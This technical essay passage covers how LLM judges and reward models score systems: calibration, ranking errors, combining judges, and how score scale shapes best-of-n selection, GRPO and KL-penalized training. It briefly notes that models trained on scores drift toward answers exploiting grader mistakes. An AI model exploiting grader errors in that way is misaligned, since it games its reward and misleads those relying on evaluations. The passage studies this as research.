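Landesberg and Narayan warn that uncalibrated judge scores can reverse a ranking of systems. Their benchmark only modestly supports this warning. In it, GPT-4.1-nano judged five systems, and GPT-5 supplied the reference scores.

| Judge's scores | Typical error in a system's average | Pairs of systems in the right order | Best system identified |
|---|---|---|---|
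| Raw | 0.083 | 90.9% | 79.6% |
| Recalibrated with an increasing curve | 0.022 | 91.8% | 84.1% |
| Recalibrated with answer length as well | 0.026 | 94.4% | 89.5% |

Recalibration with an increasing curve removed nearly three-quarters of the error but raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by less than one percentage point. Adding length improved the order but made the values slightly less accurate. The error figures exclude the deliberately bad system, while the other two columns include it. Two of the five systems were the same model with the same instructions, so their order was close to arbitrary, and this pair may account for a good part of the remaining ordering mistakes.

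The raw averages were much less useful as measurements. None of their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. These intervals account for sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of prompts grows, but not for the judge's bias, which stays the same. In the public sample of these data that Sood reanalyzed, the judge's scores for one system had a standard deviation of 0.13. With 5,000 prompts, that gives an interval of about ±0.004, but the raw average was typically off by 0.083.

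On 15 prompts in the same sample, a model with its standard instructions averaged 0.007 higher than the same model with modified instructions on the judge's scores, but 0.087 lower on the reference scores. Yet the judge had correctly ordered four of the six pairs it didn't tie. Fifteen prompts are too few to prove much, but they show how a judge can correctly order most of the pairs it separates and still get the order of the averages wrong.

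#### Accurate judges, wrong rankings

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that a fairly accurate judge can reverse a ranking completely. Suppose a judge's own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and 80 of them are right. One model gets the same 80 right and 5 more. It agrees with the key on 95 questions, the 80 that both got right and the 15 that both got wrong. A better model gets the same 80 right and 10 more, but it scores only 90 because each extra correct answer contradicts the key.

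Real models don't nest so neatly. When Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU exam questions, supplied the answer key for the top ten models on a public leaderboard, their order changed a great deal but did not reverse. An answer key is also cruder than a judge that reads each answer against a rubric, and the top ten models have similar scores. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a finding by Brocai and Becker that judges ranking texts disagree mostly about pairs of similar quality, which limits the damage to the overall ranking.

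For right-or-wrong answers it is easy to see what goes wrong. Let *b* be the share of a system's answers that are correct, *p* the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and *q* the share of wrong answers that it fails. The judge's pass rate is then

$$(1-q) + (p+q-1)\,b$$

If *p* and *q* are the same for every system and add up to more than 1, the pass rate rises with *b*, so the judge ranks the systems correctly however inaccurate it is. The ranking can go wrong only if the judge treats some systems differently from others, which a high agreement rate doesn't rule out. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that agrees with the truth on 85% of answers can put a system's pass rate up to 15 points above or below its true value, so agreement alone guarantees the order only of systems more than 30 points apart. For systems 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99%.

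Even a judge that treats all systems equally can rank them wrongly when there are three or more grades. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) examine when the true order of systems can be recovered from a judge's scores without any reference scores. With two grades it can, if the judge errs alike for all systems and is more likely to give the higher grade to answers that deserve it than to answers that don't. With three or more it generally can't, even with unlimited data. In an invented example, system X gets a 2 on every prompt, while system Y gets 30% ones, 35% twos and 35% threes, for an average of 2.05. If the judge is accurate, Y is better. But the same scores would result if the judge gave a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 1. Then 60% of Y's answers would deserve a 1, its true average would be 1.75, and X would be better.

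#### Win rates

Sood proposes comparing systems by win rate instead, the share of prompts on which one system's answer scores higher than the other's, with ties counting as half. Win rates depend only on the order of the two answers to each prompt, so no strictly increasing transformation of the scores can change them, even one that differs from prompt to prompt. They also ignore the size of each win. A system that wins 60% of prompts by 0.01 and loses the other 40% by 0.30 has the higher win rate, but its average score is 0.114 lower. Sood grants that win rates are insufficient for safety thresholds or for weighing benefits against costs, and defends them for judges whose score differences mean little. That seems right for the judge in this sample, which gave 61% of one system's answers a score of exactly 0.85.

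### Correcting an average with a few labeled answers

A developer who needs the average itself can estimate the judge's bias from a small sample and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose the judge has scored *N* answers, and another *n* answers have both a judge score *s̃* and a reference score *s*. The corrected average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j-\tilde s_j\right)$$

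If the judge's average over 10,000 answers is 0.80, and on 100 labeled answers it averages 0.78 while the reference scores average 0.70, the estimate is 0.80 − 0.08, or 0.72. The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, provided both samples come from the same source. It can still be noisier than the labels alone if the judge tracks them badly. Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, therefore use a version that multiplies every judge score by a weight λ:

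$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j-\lambda\,\tilde s_j\right)$$

With λ at 0 the judge drops out and the estimate is 0.70, and with λ at 0.5 it is 0.71. The weight that minimizes the variance is

$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,\tilde s)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}$$

If λ is free to take this value, the judge's zero point and unit no longer matter. A judge that divides every score by ten gets ten times the weight. Divekar and Majumder keep λ between 0 and 1, which would prevent this adjustment. A nonlinear transformation still matters, because it changes the correlation ρ between judge and reference scores.

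#### At most twice the labels

Even with unlimited judge scores, the correction helps no more than multiplying the number of labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is that correlation. With 100 labels, the result is equivalent to having at most 133 labels if the correlation is 0.5, 196 if it is 0.7, and 526 if it is 0.9.

High correlations with the truth are hard to achieve when the system under test is good. If 90% of its answers are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with the truth 90% of the time but gives no information about which answers are correct. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the system's success rate, the squared correlation ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at best double the effective number of labels. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could at best quadruple it. In their tests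 on MMLU and MT-Bench with pass-or-fail judging, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat.

Divekar and Majumder found similar values when they estimated the share of a shopping search's first four results that were relevant, using 30 labeled queries and Claude 3 Sonnet or Haiku as judge. Using the labels alone gave a standard error of 4.45 percentage points.

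| Queries scored only by the judge | Sonnet | Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.45 | 4.02 |
| 3,000 | 3.67 | 4.10 |
| 60,000 | 4.45 | 4.80 |

The best result, 3.45, is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as many labels. With 60,000 extra queries, the gain disappeared. This is odd, because more judge scores should never hurt if the weight is well chosen. Either the weight was poorly chosen or the estimates of the standard errors are noisy. Divekar and Majumder then used 100 labeled queries to choose among three versions of a live search system, and a test on real customers confirmed their choice.

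#### Borrowing a correction from another system

Landesberg and Narayan report a much larger saving. With 250 reference scores, they ordered 99% of the pairs among five systems correctly, at one-fourteenth of the cost of scoring every answer with GPT-5. This doesn't contradict the limit of two, because they compare the cost with that of labeling every answer. None of their 13 methods is a plain average of the labeled answers, so the result doesn't show how much the judge added. They also learned the correction from one system's answers and applied it to the other four.

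Borrowing saves labels but brings back the risk that the judge treats systems differently. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend using 50 to 200 labeled answers from each new system to check whether the corrected scores are right on average. Their correction failed this check on the deliberately unhelpful system. In a separate test on programming problems, the correction also failed when GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, which the model overrated by 0.065. Passing the check doesn't show that the scores are right for every kind of answer, since errors in opposite directions can cancel.

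The mix of good and bad answers can also change. In a test on pairs of answers, the first answer was better in about 51% of cases. When Landesberg and Narayan learned the correction from a sample in which that share was only 30%, their estimate was 0.14 too low. An older method, which uses the judge's error rates *p* and *q* to solve the pass-rate formula for *b*, stayed almost unbiased. This is because the error rates need not depend on the share of good answers, whereas the average quality of answers with a given score does. But when the sample and the test had the same mix, calibration was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032 for the older method.

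### Adding up rubric items, judges and votes

A grader's score for a single answer is often itself a sum of scores on separate criteria. Suppose a rubric gives up to 5 points for accuracy and up to 10 for style. Answer A gets 5 and 6, answer B gets 3 and 9, and B wins by 12 to 11. If style also counted out of 5, the same judgments would give A 8 points and B 7.5, so A would win even though the two answers rank the same as before on each criterion.

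An item's influence on the total depends more on how widely its scores spread than on its official maximum. An item on which every candidate gets 8 has no influence on the choice, whatever its weight. If two items are uncorrelated and the first has twice the standard deviation of the second, the first supplies 80% of the variance of the total. Dividing each item's scores by their standard deviation gives the items equal spread, but when candidates hardly differ on an item, it magnifies differences that may be only noise. The same candidate wins under any scaling only when it scores at least as high as its rivals on every item and higher than each of them on at least one.

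#### Averaging scores or averaging ranks

Several judges can be combined by averaging either their scores or their ranks. In this invented example, three judges score four candidates.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Judge 2 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Judge 3 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Average score | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average rank | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 3.67 |

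Both methods select B. Dividing judge 3's scores by ten keeps that judge's ranking the same but changes A's average to 0.507 and B's to 0.497, so averaging scores now selects A. Averaging scores gives the most influence to the judge whose scores vary most, whether or not that judge is the most accurate.

Average ranks don't change when a judge's scale does, but the winner can depend on candidates nobody would have chosen. If C and D are removed, A's average rank becomes 1.33 and B's becomes 1.67, so A wins. C and D had mattered only because judge 3 placed them between B and A. Borda counts have the same weakness. Ranks also discard the size of judge 3's objection to A. If only judge 3 noticed a serious mistake in A, that objection is the most useful information in the table, but when just two candidates are ranked, it gets no more weight than judge 1's preference of 0.05.

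#### Panels of judges

Voting avoids the problem of scale but needs judges of similar quality. Suppose three judges make independent mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. If one is right 90% of the time and the others 70%, the majority is right only 87% of the time, which is worse than using the best judge alone. The best weight for a vote is the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. This is 2.20 for the first judge and 0.85 for each of the others, so the other two together can't outvote the first. Setting these weights requires knowing each judge's actual accuracy, not just which judge is best.

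Published results on panels of judges are mixed. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which tests how often models make claims that their source documents don't support, found that a majority vote of three judges could improve on single judges, though o3-mini-high alone did better on one set of questions. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a majority vote of five judges was no better than the best single judge. The judges tended to depart from the human verdict on the same cases, and voting helps little when judges share their mistakes. The paper also describes an earlier analysis in which the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time even when all twelve judges preferred the same answer.

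#### Votes weighted by score

For problems with a short final answer, a system can generate many solutions, group those that reach the same answer, and add up the grader's scores in each group. Suppose three solutions reach 12, each with a score of 0.4, and two reach 15, each with a score of 0.7. The totals are 1.2 and 1.4, so the system picks 15. If each score is replaced by its square root before adding, the totals are 1.90 and 1.67, and the system picks 12.

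In weighted voting, even adding a constant to every score can change the winner. Adding 1 gives totals of 4.2 for 12 and 3.4 for 15, because the larger group has three scores and so gains 3 points. The larger the constant, the closer the result is to a plain majority vote. Raising positive scores to a high power instead brings the result closer to best-of-n selection. Reward-model scores have an arbitrary zero point, so they are unsuitable for weighted voting until they are converted into something like probabilities.

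### Candidates scored by different graders

When different graders score different candidates, for example because each grader covers one subject or a developer changed graders halfway through, differences in severity no longer cancel. The simplest fix is to subtract each grader's own average from its scores. This works if candidates were assigned to graders at random. If the harsh grader happened to get worse candidates, subtracting its average also removes a real difference in quality. Separating severity from quality then requires some candidates that the graders have all scored.

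Graders can also differ in reliability, the share of the variance in their scores that reflects real differences. The psychologist Truman Kelley published a formula for this case in the 1920s:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{reliability} \times \text{score} + (1-\text{reliability}) \times \text{mean}$$

The formula moves less reliable scores further toward the mean. Suppose the mean is 60 for both graders. A candidate with a score of 80 from a grader with reliability 0.5 gets an estimate of 70. A candidate with a score of 75 from a grader with reliability 0.9 gets an estimate of 73.5, and is probably the better of the two despite the lower score.

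This situation will come up often, because noisy graders produce the most extreme scores. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and each grader scores eight candidates. The highest score then averages about 80 for the noisy grader and 75 for the reliable one, so picking the highest score overall favors candidates that the noisy grader overrated. Below the mean, the formula raises scores instead of lowering them. A 40 from the noisy grader becomes 50, while a 45 from the reliable one becomes only 46.5.

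Standardizing measures each score in standard deviations from its grader's mean. In the example, both candidates are about 1.4 standard deviations above their graders' means, so they nearly tie. Standardizing corrects for differences in severity and spread, but it treats both graders as equally informative.

When a single grader has scored everyone, Kelley's formula keeps the candidates in the same order, so it can't change the choice. With two graders it can, so the reliabilities and the mean have to be about right. They also have to fit the candidates in question, since reliability falls when candidates are more alike. Even with correct values, the formula gives only a best guess. Under the normality assumptions above, the candidate with the estimate of 73.5 has about a 67% chance of being better than the other.

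### Errors in the size of a difference

A judge can put two systems in the right order and still misstate the gap between them. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, found this in a study of decompiled code, which is source code that software reconstructs from a compiled program. Decompiled code is hard to read, but language models can rewrite it with sensible names and comments. Claude Haiku 4.5 and one human volunteer each rated 20 pairs of raw and rewritten code on a scale from 1 to 5.

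| | Human: raw, rewritten, gap | Judge: raw, rewritten, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 3.00, 4.25, 1.25 | 1.30, 4.75, 3.45 |
| Names | 2.05, 4.60, 2.55 | 1.10, 4.65, 3.55 |
| Structure | 3.65, 4.25, 0.60 | 3.15, 4.50, 1.35 |
| Comments | 1.45, 4.90, 3.45 | 1.00, 4.85, 3.85 |

The judge and the human both preferred the rewritten code in nearly every pair, and their ratings of overall usefulness had a Spearman correlation of 0.77. But the judge's gap in overall usefulness between raw and rewritten code was 2.8 times as large as the human's, mostly because the judge rated the raw code much lower. The correlation is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Half of the 40 ratings were of raw code and half of rewritten code, so the two raters could get a high correlation just by rating the rewritten code higher.

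The sample is very small. Asjad did not plan the comparison in advance, and the volunteer had no experience analyzing decompiled code. When the volunteer rated four of the pairs a second time, only a quarter of the ratings exactly matched the first ones. Asjad therefore calls the result a divergence between two unvalidated instruments, not a proven error by the judge.

It would still matter to anyone who had to pay for the rewriting. If the rewriting were worth its cost only with a gain of two points, the judge's ratings would justify paying for it, but the volunteer's would not. Judges do not always exaggerate, however. On 20 prompts in the data that Sood reanalyzed, the judge scored ordinary answers 0.54 higher than deliberately unhelpful ones, a smaller gap than the 0.65 in the reference scores.

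## Training and sampling by the size of the score

Developers also use graders to train language models. Some training methods use only the order of the answers to each prompt, so distorting the scores without changing that order doesn't affect them, just as it doesn't affect best-of-n selection. Reinforcement learning usually uses the sizes of the scores, so two graders that rank every answer identically can produce different trained models.

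### Training on the order alone

Rejection sampling that keeps the top answer to each prompt is one method that uses only the order of the scores. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, also cite later attempts to make a single model reproduce the behavior of best-of-n selection. Ideally, one answer from such a model would be as good as the best of *n* answers from the original.

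Let *F*(*y*) be the share of the original model's answers that score no higher than answer *y*. If no two answers tie, best-of-n selection multiplies the probability of *y* by a factor that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives as

$$n\,F(y)^{\,n-1}$$

With *n* = 4, the median answer becomes half as likely, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely, and the best answer becomes four times as likely. A strictly increasing transformation of the scores doesn't change *F*, so it doesn't change what the model learns.

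Another method trains the model on preference pairs. The developer pairs the highest-scored answer to each prompt with the lowest-scored one, then uses direct preference optimization to make the model more likely to write the first relative to the second. The training data record only which answer scored higher. The size of the scores still matters if the developer keeps only pairs with a large gap, because more of the pairs then come from prompts on which the grader's scores vary widely.

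### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods, so called because researchers call the model under training the policy. One step of training works roughly like this:

1. The model writes *G* answers to a prompt, and the grader scores them.
2. The training program subtracts a baseline, usually an average score, from each score. The result is the answer's advantage.
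3. It changes the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

In symbols, leaving out refinements that limit the size of each step, the parameters move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$$

where *A*<sub>i</sub> is the advantage of answer *y*<sub>i</sub> and ∇ log π(*y*<sub>i</sub>) is the change in parameters that raises the log-probability of that answer fastest.

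Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular version, normalizes the scores within each group of answers:

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that every token in an answer gets the same advantage because the score arrives only when the answer is complete. The group mean estimates the model's expected score on the prompt, which older methods trained a separate network to predict.

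Here are the advantages for two sets of scores with the same order.

| Scores | Lowest answer | Second-lowest | Second-highest | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | −0.85 | −0.57 | −0.28 | +1.70 |

The answer that scored 3 has the same score and rank in both cases, but it becomes more likely in one and less likely in the other, where the score of 10 raises the mean above 3.

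Normalization removes the zero point and the unit of the scale, even if they differ from prompt to prompt. Grader P, which divided every true quality by ten, would produce the same advantages as the true qualities. Stretching the scale changes the advantages only if the stretching is uneven and the group contains at least three different scores. With two answers, or with scores that only mark answers right or wrong, the advantages depend only on which answers got the higher score.

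As with rubric items, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 give the same advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

### The optimum under a penalty

A model trained only to get high scores tends to drift toward answers that exploit the grader's mistakes. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, π<sub>0</sub>, from which training starts. The usual penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π<sub>0</sub>) over the answers that the trained model π writes. Training then tries to maximize

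$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

and the best possible model is

$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting π\* into the objective turns it into β log *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*). The first part is the same for every model, and the second is zero for π\* and negative for any other model.

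Suppose the base model writes each of four answers with equal probability, and β is 2. The last row shows best-of-4 selection from the same base model for comparison.

| Scores | Lowest answer | Second-lowest | Second-highest | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10% | 17% | 28% | 46% |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3% | 9% | 24% | 64% |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 1% | 2% | 3% | 94% |
| Best-of-4, any of these scores | 0.4% | 6% | 25% | 68% |

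Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because *Z* cancels it. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a developer can undo it by doubling β. But no value of β undoes the change in the top answer's score from 4 to 10. Setting β to 8.6 brings that answer's share back to 46%, but the others then get 16%, 18% and 20% instead of 10%, 17% and 28%. A single β also can't suit all prompts if the grader spreads its scores more widely on some than on others.

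A developer can also make this kind of training depend only on the order of the scores by replacing each score with log *F*(*y*), the logarithm of its percentile. If β is set to 1/(*n* − 1), the optimum in the formula is then exactly the distribution that best-of-n selection produces. The developer has to estimate the percentiles from a sample of the base model's answers to each prompt.

### Soft best-of-n

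*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a way to approach the penalized optimum without training. It draws *n* candidates and picks candidate *i* with probability

$$\frac{e^{s_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j/\lambda}}$$

When λ is close to 0, soft best-of-n is ordinary best-of-n selection. When λ is very large, it chooses at random, which is the same as using the base model. The sizes of the scores matter just as they do in training. If the four candidates are the four answers in the table and λ is 2, soft best-of-n picks them with the percentages in the first three rows.

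As *n* grows, the results approach the penalized optimum with β equal to λ. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the KL divergence between the two is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/*n*. With 16 candidates and λ at 0.5, this bound is 0.09, so the two distributions are close. With λ at 0.1, the bound is 344, which is too large to be informative. Sharper selection, which uses a smaller λ, therefore needs many more candidates to get a useful bound.

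Aminian and colleagues report that the softer choice reduces the harm from optimizing against a grader's errors, especially with low-quality graders, so it may be worth making when the grader is poor. Their analysis measures error in a way that depends on how sharp the choice is. The measure equals the mean squared error when the choice ignores the scores, and it approaches the square of the largest single error as the choice approaches ordinary best-of-n selection. The developer still has to fit λ to the grader's scale.

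### Changing the scale on purpose

Since an increasing transformation changes the result of training, some transformations may work better than others. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived one from a definition of the goal. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer, and they want the trained model to favor answers in proportion to the probability that they are good (raised to a power that sets how strongly). Comparing this goal with the formula for the penalized optimum shows that the score should be the logarithm of that probability. For a Bradley–Terry reward model with score *r*, it is

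$$u = \log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

where *r*<sub>ref</sub> is the score of the reference answer to the same prompt. Subtracting it is essential, because a reward model's zero point can differ between prompts and a nonlinear transformation would otherwise treat the same gap differently on each.

The new score is nearly linear for answers well below the reference and almost flat for answers well above it. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With β at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by about 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies them by only 1.01. A reward model is unlikely to measure such a small difference in quality accurately, so the tenfold shift mostly reflects noise.

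With a reference score of 3, the group's scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10 become −2.13, −1.31, −0.69 and almost 0. The second-best answer's normalized advantage rises from −0.28 to +0.43.

The transformation also changes how scores on separate qualities add up. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same total, but the first answer has a higher total after the transformation. Adding the transformed scores, which are logarithms, is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and the product is 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second, a ratio of 1.8. This is the right way to find answers that are good on both qualities if the two judgments are independent for any given answer.

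Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless. At the same distance from the starting model, training on the transformed scores improved it more than training on the raw ones. Other models judged the improvement, and one of them was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their mistakes.

#### Ranks instead of scores

Researchers have since tried other transformations. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) takes its transformation from economists' utility functions. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) replaces scores with ranks within each group, or uses ranks to refine a right-or-wrong check.

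*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) also uses only ranks. The highest-scored answer in a group gets an advantage of +2, the lowest gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. With four answers the advantages are always 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, so a score of 4 has the same effect as a score of 10 if it has the same rank. The researchers compared this method with GRPO on three sizes of Qwen3 model, using eight answers per prompt, and had GPT-5 choose between answers from the two trained models at the same training step.

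With the largest model (8 billion parameters), the rank-based version won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries at every step and temperature tested. On general chat it won 46% to 59%, losing more than it won in five of the 24 tests. It also reached GRPO's best score on held-out prompts in about half as many steps.

Part of that speed may come from larger updates rather than from the use of ranks. With eight answers, the rank-based advantages have a mean square of 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO, so they are typically about 31% larger. Choi and colleagues connect the larger updates with both the faster progress and the faster movement away from the starting model. Enlarging GRPO's advantages by 31% would show how much of the gain comes from update size.

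Like average ranks, these advantages don't reflect how serious a mistake is. An answer with a dangerous mistake gets −2, the same as a good answer that is only slightly worse than seven other good ones.

### Reward variance

A model can learn very slowly from a grader that ranks all the answers correctly. If the grader gives almost the same score to every answer the model is likely to write, the advantages are close to zero before any normalization, and training hardly changes the model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, use the term reward variance for the variance of the grader's scores over the model's own answers to a prompt.

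Raising average quality by a fixed amount provably takes time at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for any language model that chooses each token in the standard way. Low variance flattens the slope that training follows and limits how fast that slope can change, so training can't quickly leave the flat region.

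Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by 100, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The variance then depends on how far apart a reward model scores likely answers. If a reward model uses most of its range to separate sensible answers from gibberish, its scores will vary little across the answers of a model that never writes gibberish.

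Razin and colleagues also prove that, for any starting model, there is a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but raises true quality arbitrarily slowly, and another that ranks nearly every pair wrong but raises it quickly. The inaccurate one scores a single good answer far higher than every other answer. They prove in another theorem that which of two reward models is better depends on the language model being trained.

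These two results assume a tabular policy, a much simpler model in which every possible answer has its own adjustable number. Training such a model on one answer teaches it nothing about similar answers. All three theorems also assume that each step averages over every possible answer, whereas real training uses a sample.

#### A test with squeezed scores

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They treated the scores of ArmoRM, a reward model, as the true measure of quality. They then made a second version of these scores, with the same order but smaller differences between scores, and trained five ordinary reward models to imitate the original scores.

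| Scores used for training | Reward variance | Pairs of the model's own answers in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary reward models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| True quality | 0.26 | 100% |
| True quality, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed scores improved true quality much more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the ordinary reward models worked better than training on true quality itself. Such models lost their advantage with longer training, because the true quality they produced leveled off sooner and could start to fall.

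After one training pass, the increase in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only about half a dozen reward models, one of which was deliberately built to be accurate but produce slow improvement. Razin and colleagues note that the relation between accuracy and improvement can differ with other reward models.

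High variance alone isn't enough either. In a test with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but true quality didn't rise to match because the model's accuracy was low.

Squeezed scores do no harm in best-of-n selection. GRPO should also avoid much of the problem if the squeezing is uniform, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. This division can't help if all the answers in a group get exactly the same score.

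### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Which scores are wrong matters as well as how far they are spread. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort a grader's errors by their effect on policy-gradient training:

- *Harmful* errors give a bad answer the highest score, or give it a middling score when the model is more likely to write it than the best answer.
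- *Benign* errors concern answers that the model almost never writes, or leave an answer's score below the model's starting average. (Scoring the best answer that low is still harmful.)
- *Beneficial* errors give a low score to a mediocre answer that the model is more likely to write than the best one.

The last kind is surprising, but the reason is simple. In the most basic version of their theory, each answer has an adjustable number behind its probability, and that number grows at the rate

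$$\pi(y)\,\big(s(y)-\bar s\big)$$

where *s̄* is the model's current average score. A likely answer with a modest advantage can therefore grow faster than a rare answer with a large one.

Suppose the best answer has quality 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has quality 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have quality −1. The average quality is −0.62. The mediocre answer's logit then grows at a rate of 0.284, and the best answer's at 0.016. Once the model writes the mediocre answer almost every time, the average is close to 0.8. By then the best answer is rare and only slightly better than average, so training nearly stops. If the grader wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer scores above average, and the model moves directly toward it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this error saves can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare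 enough at the start.

The same error would harm best-of-n selection, because four candidates from this starting model lack the best answer 96% of the time, and the grader could no longer distinguish the mediocre answer from the bad ones. A rare answer with an inflated score can also dominate best-of-n selection when *n* is large, but it has little effect on early training because the model seldom writes it. The proof is little reassurance about long training, however, because the answers it covers must be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts.

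The theory assumes a single prompt, exact averages over all answers, and a linear softmax policy. Such a policy is a simple model that gives each answer a fixed list of features and learns only their weights. The theorem on beneficial errors also assumes that no two answers share features. If the best and the mediocre answer are similar, learning to write one can help with the other, so training won't necessarily get stuck on the mediocre answer.

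#### Partial credit

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on the question of whether to give partial credit. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the answer with a verb. One scheme gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only for following both.

When the model started out much better at one of the two instructions, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing scheme could teach it both. When the two were about equally hard at the start, both schemes tended to work.

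The all-or-nothing scheme never reverses the order of two partial-credit scores, but it can turn different scores into ties, so for best-of-n selection it can only lose information. In training, it can reverse the sign of an answer's advantage. Suppose that one of eight answers follows both instructions, five follow one and two follow neither. Partial credit gives each of the five an advantage of +0.21, which makes them more likely, while the all-or-nothing scheme gives each of them −0.38, which makes them less likely.

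Partial credit can still help. In some of the paper's other tests, models trained with partial credit learned both instructions quickly, even where all-or-nothing scoring failed. The paper also cites earlier work in which a model almost never succeeded completely at first. In that work, starting with partial credit and then switching to all-or-nothing scoring worked better than using all-or-nothing scoring throughout.

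#### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary accuracy counts an item as correct if the preferred answer outscores all the rejected ones. The harm-aware version also counts it as correct if all the rejected answers score below the average for answers from the model that will be trained, because training is then unlikely to move the model toward them. Computing that average requires a sample of the model's answers. A variant gives less weight to items whose answers the model is unlikely to write.

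Shang and colleagues compared the measures by training four language models with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM's scores as the true quality. The harm-aware measure was usually a better predictor than ordinary accuracy of which reward models would produce the largest improvement, and using it to pick a reward model usually led to a smaller loss of quality. Weighting by probability did not consistently help.

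Even so, the rank correlation with actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. One possible weakness is that if a reward model scores the test answers below the language model's own answers, it gets full credit without ordering the test answers. That could easily happen when weaker models wrote the test answers.

### What RewardBench 2 predicts

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared how well their benchmark predicts reward models' performance in selection and in training. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. The researchers used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven sets of mathematics, programming and other tasks. A reward model's average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average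 performance of the answers it chose.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), another policy-gradient method. Very low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results. But reward models built from closely related language models all led to similarly good performance, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

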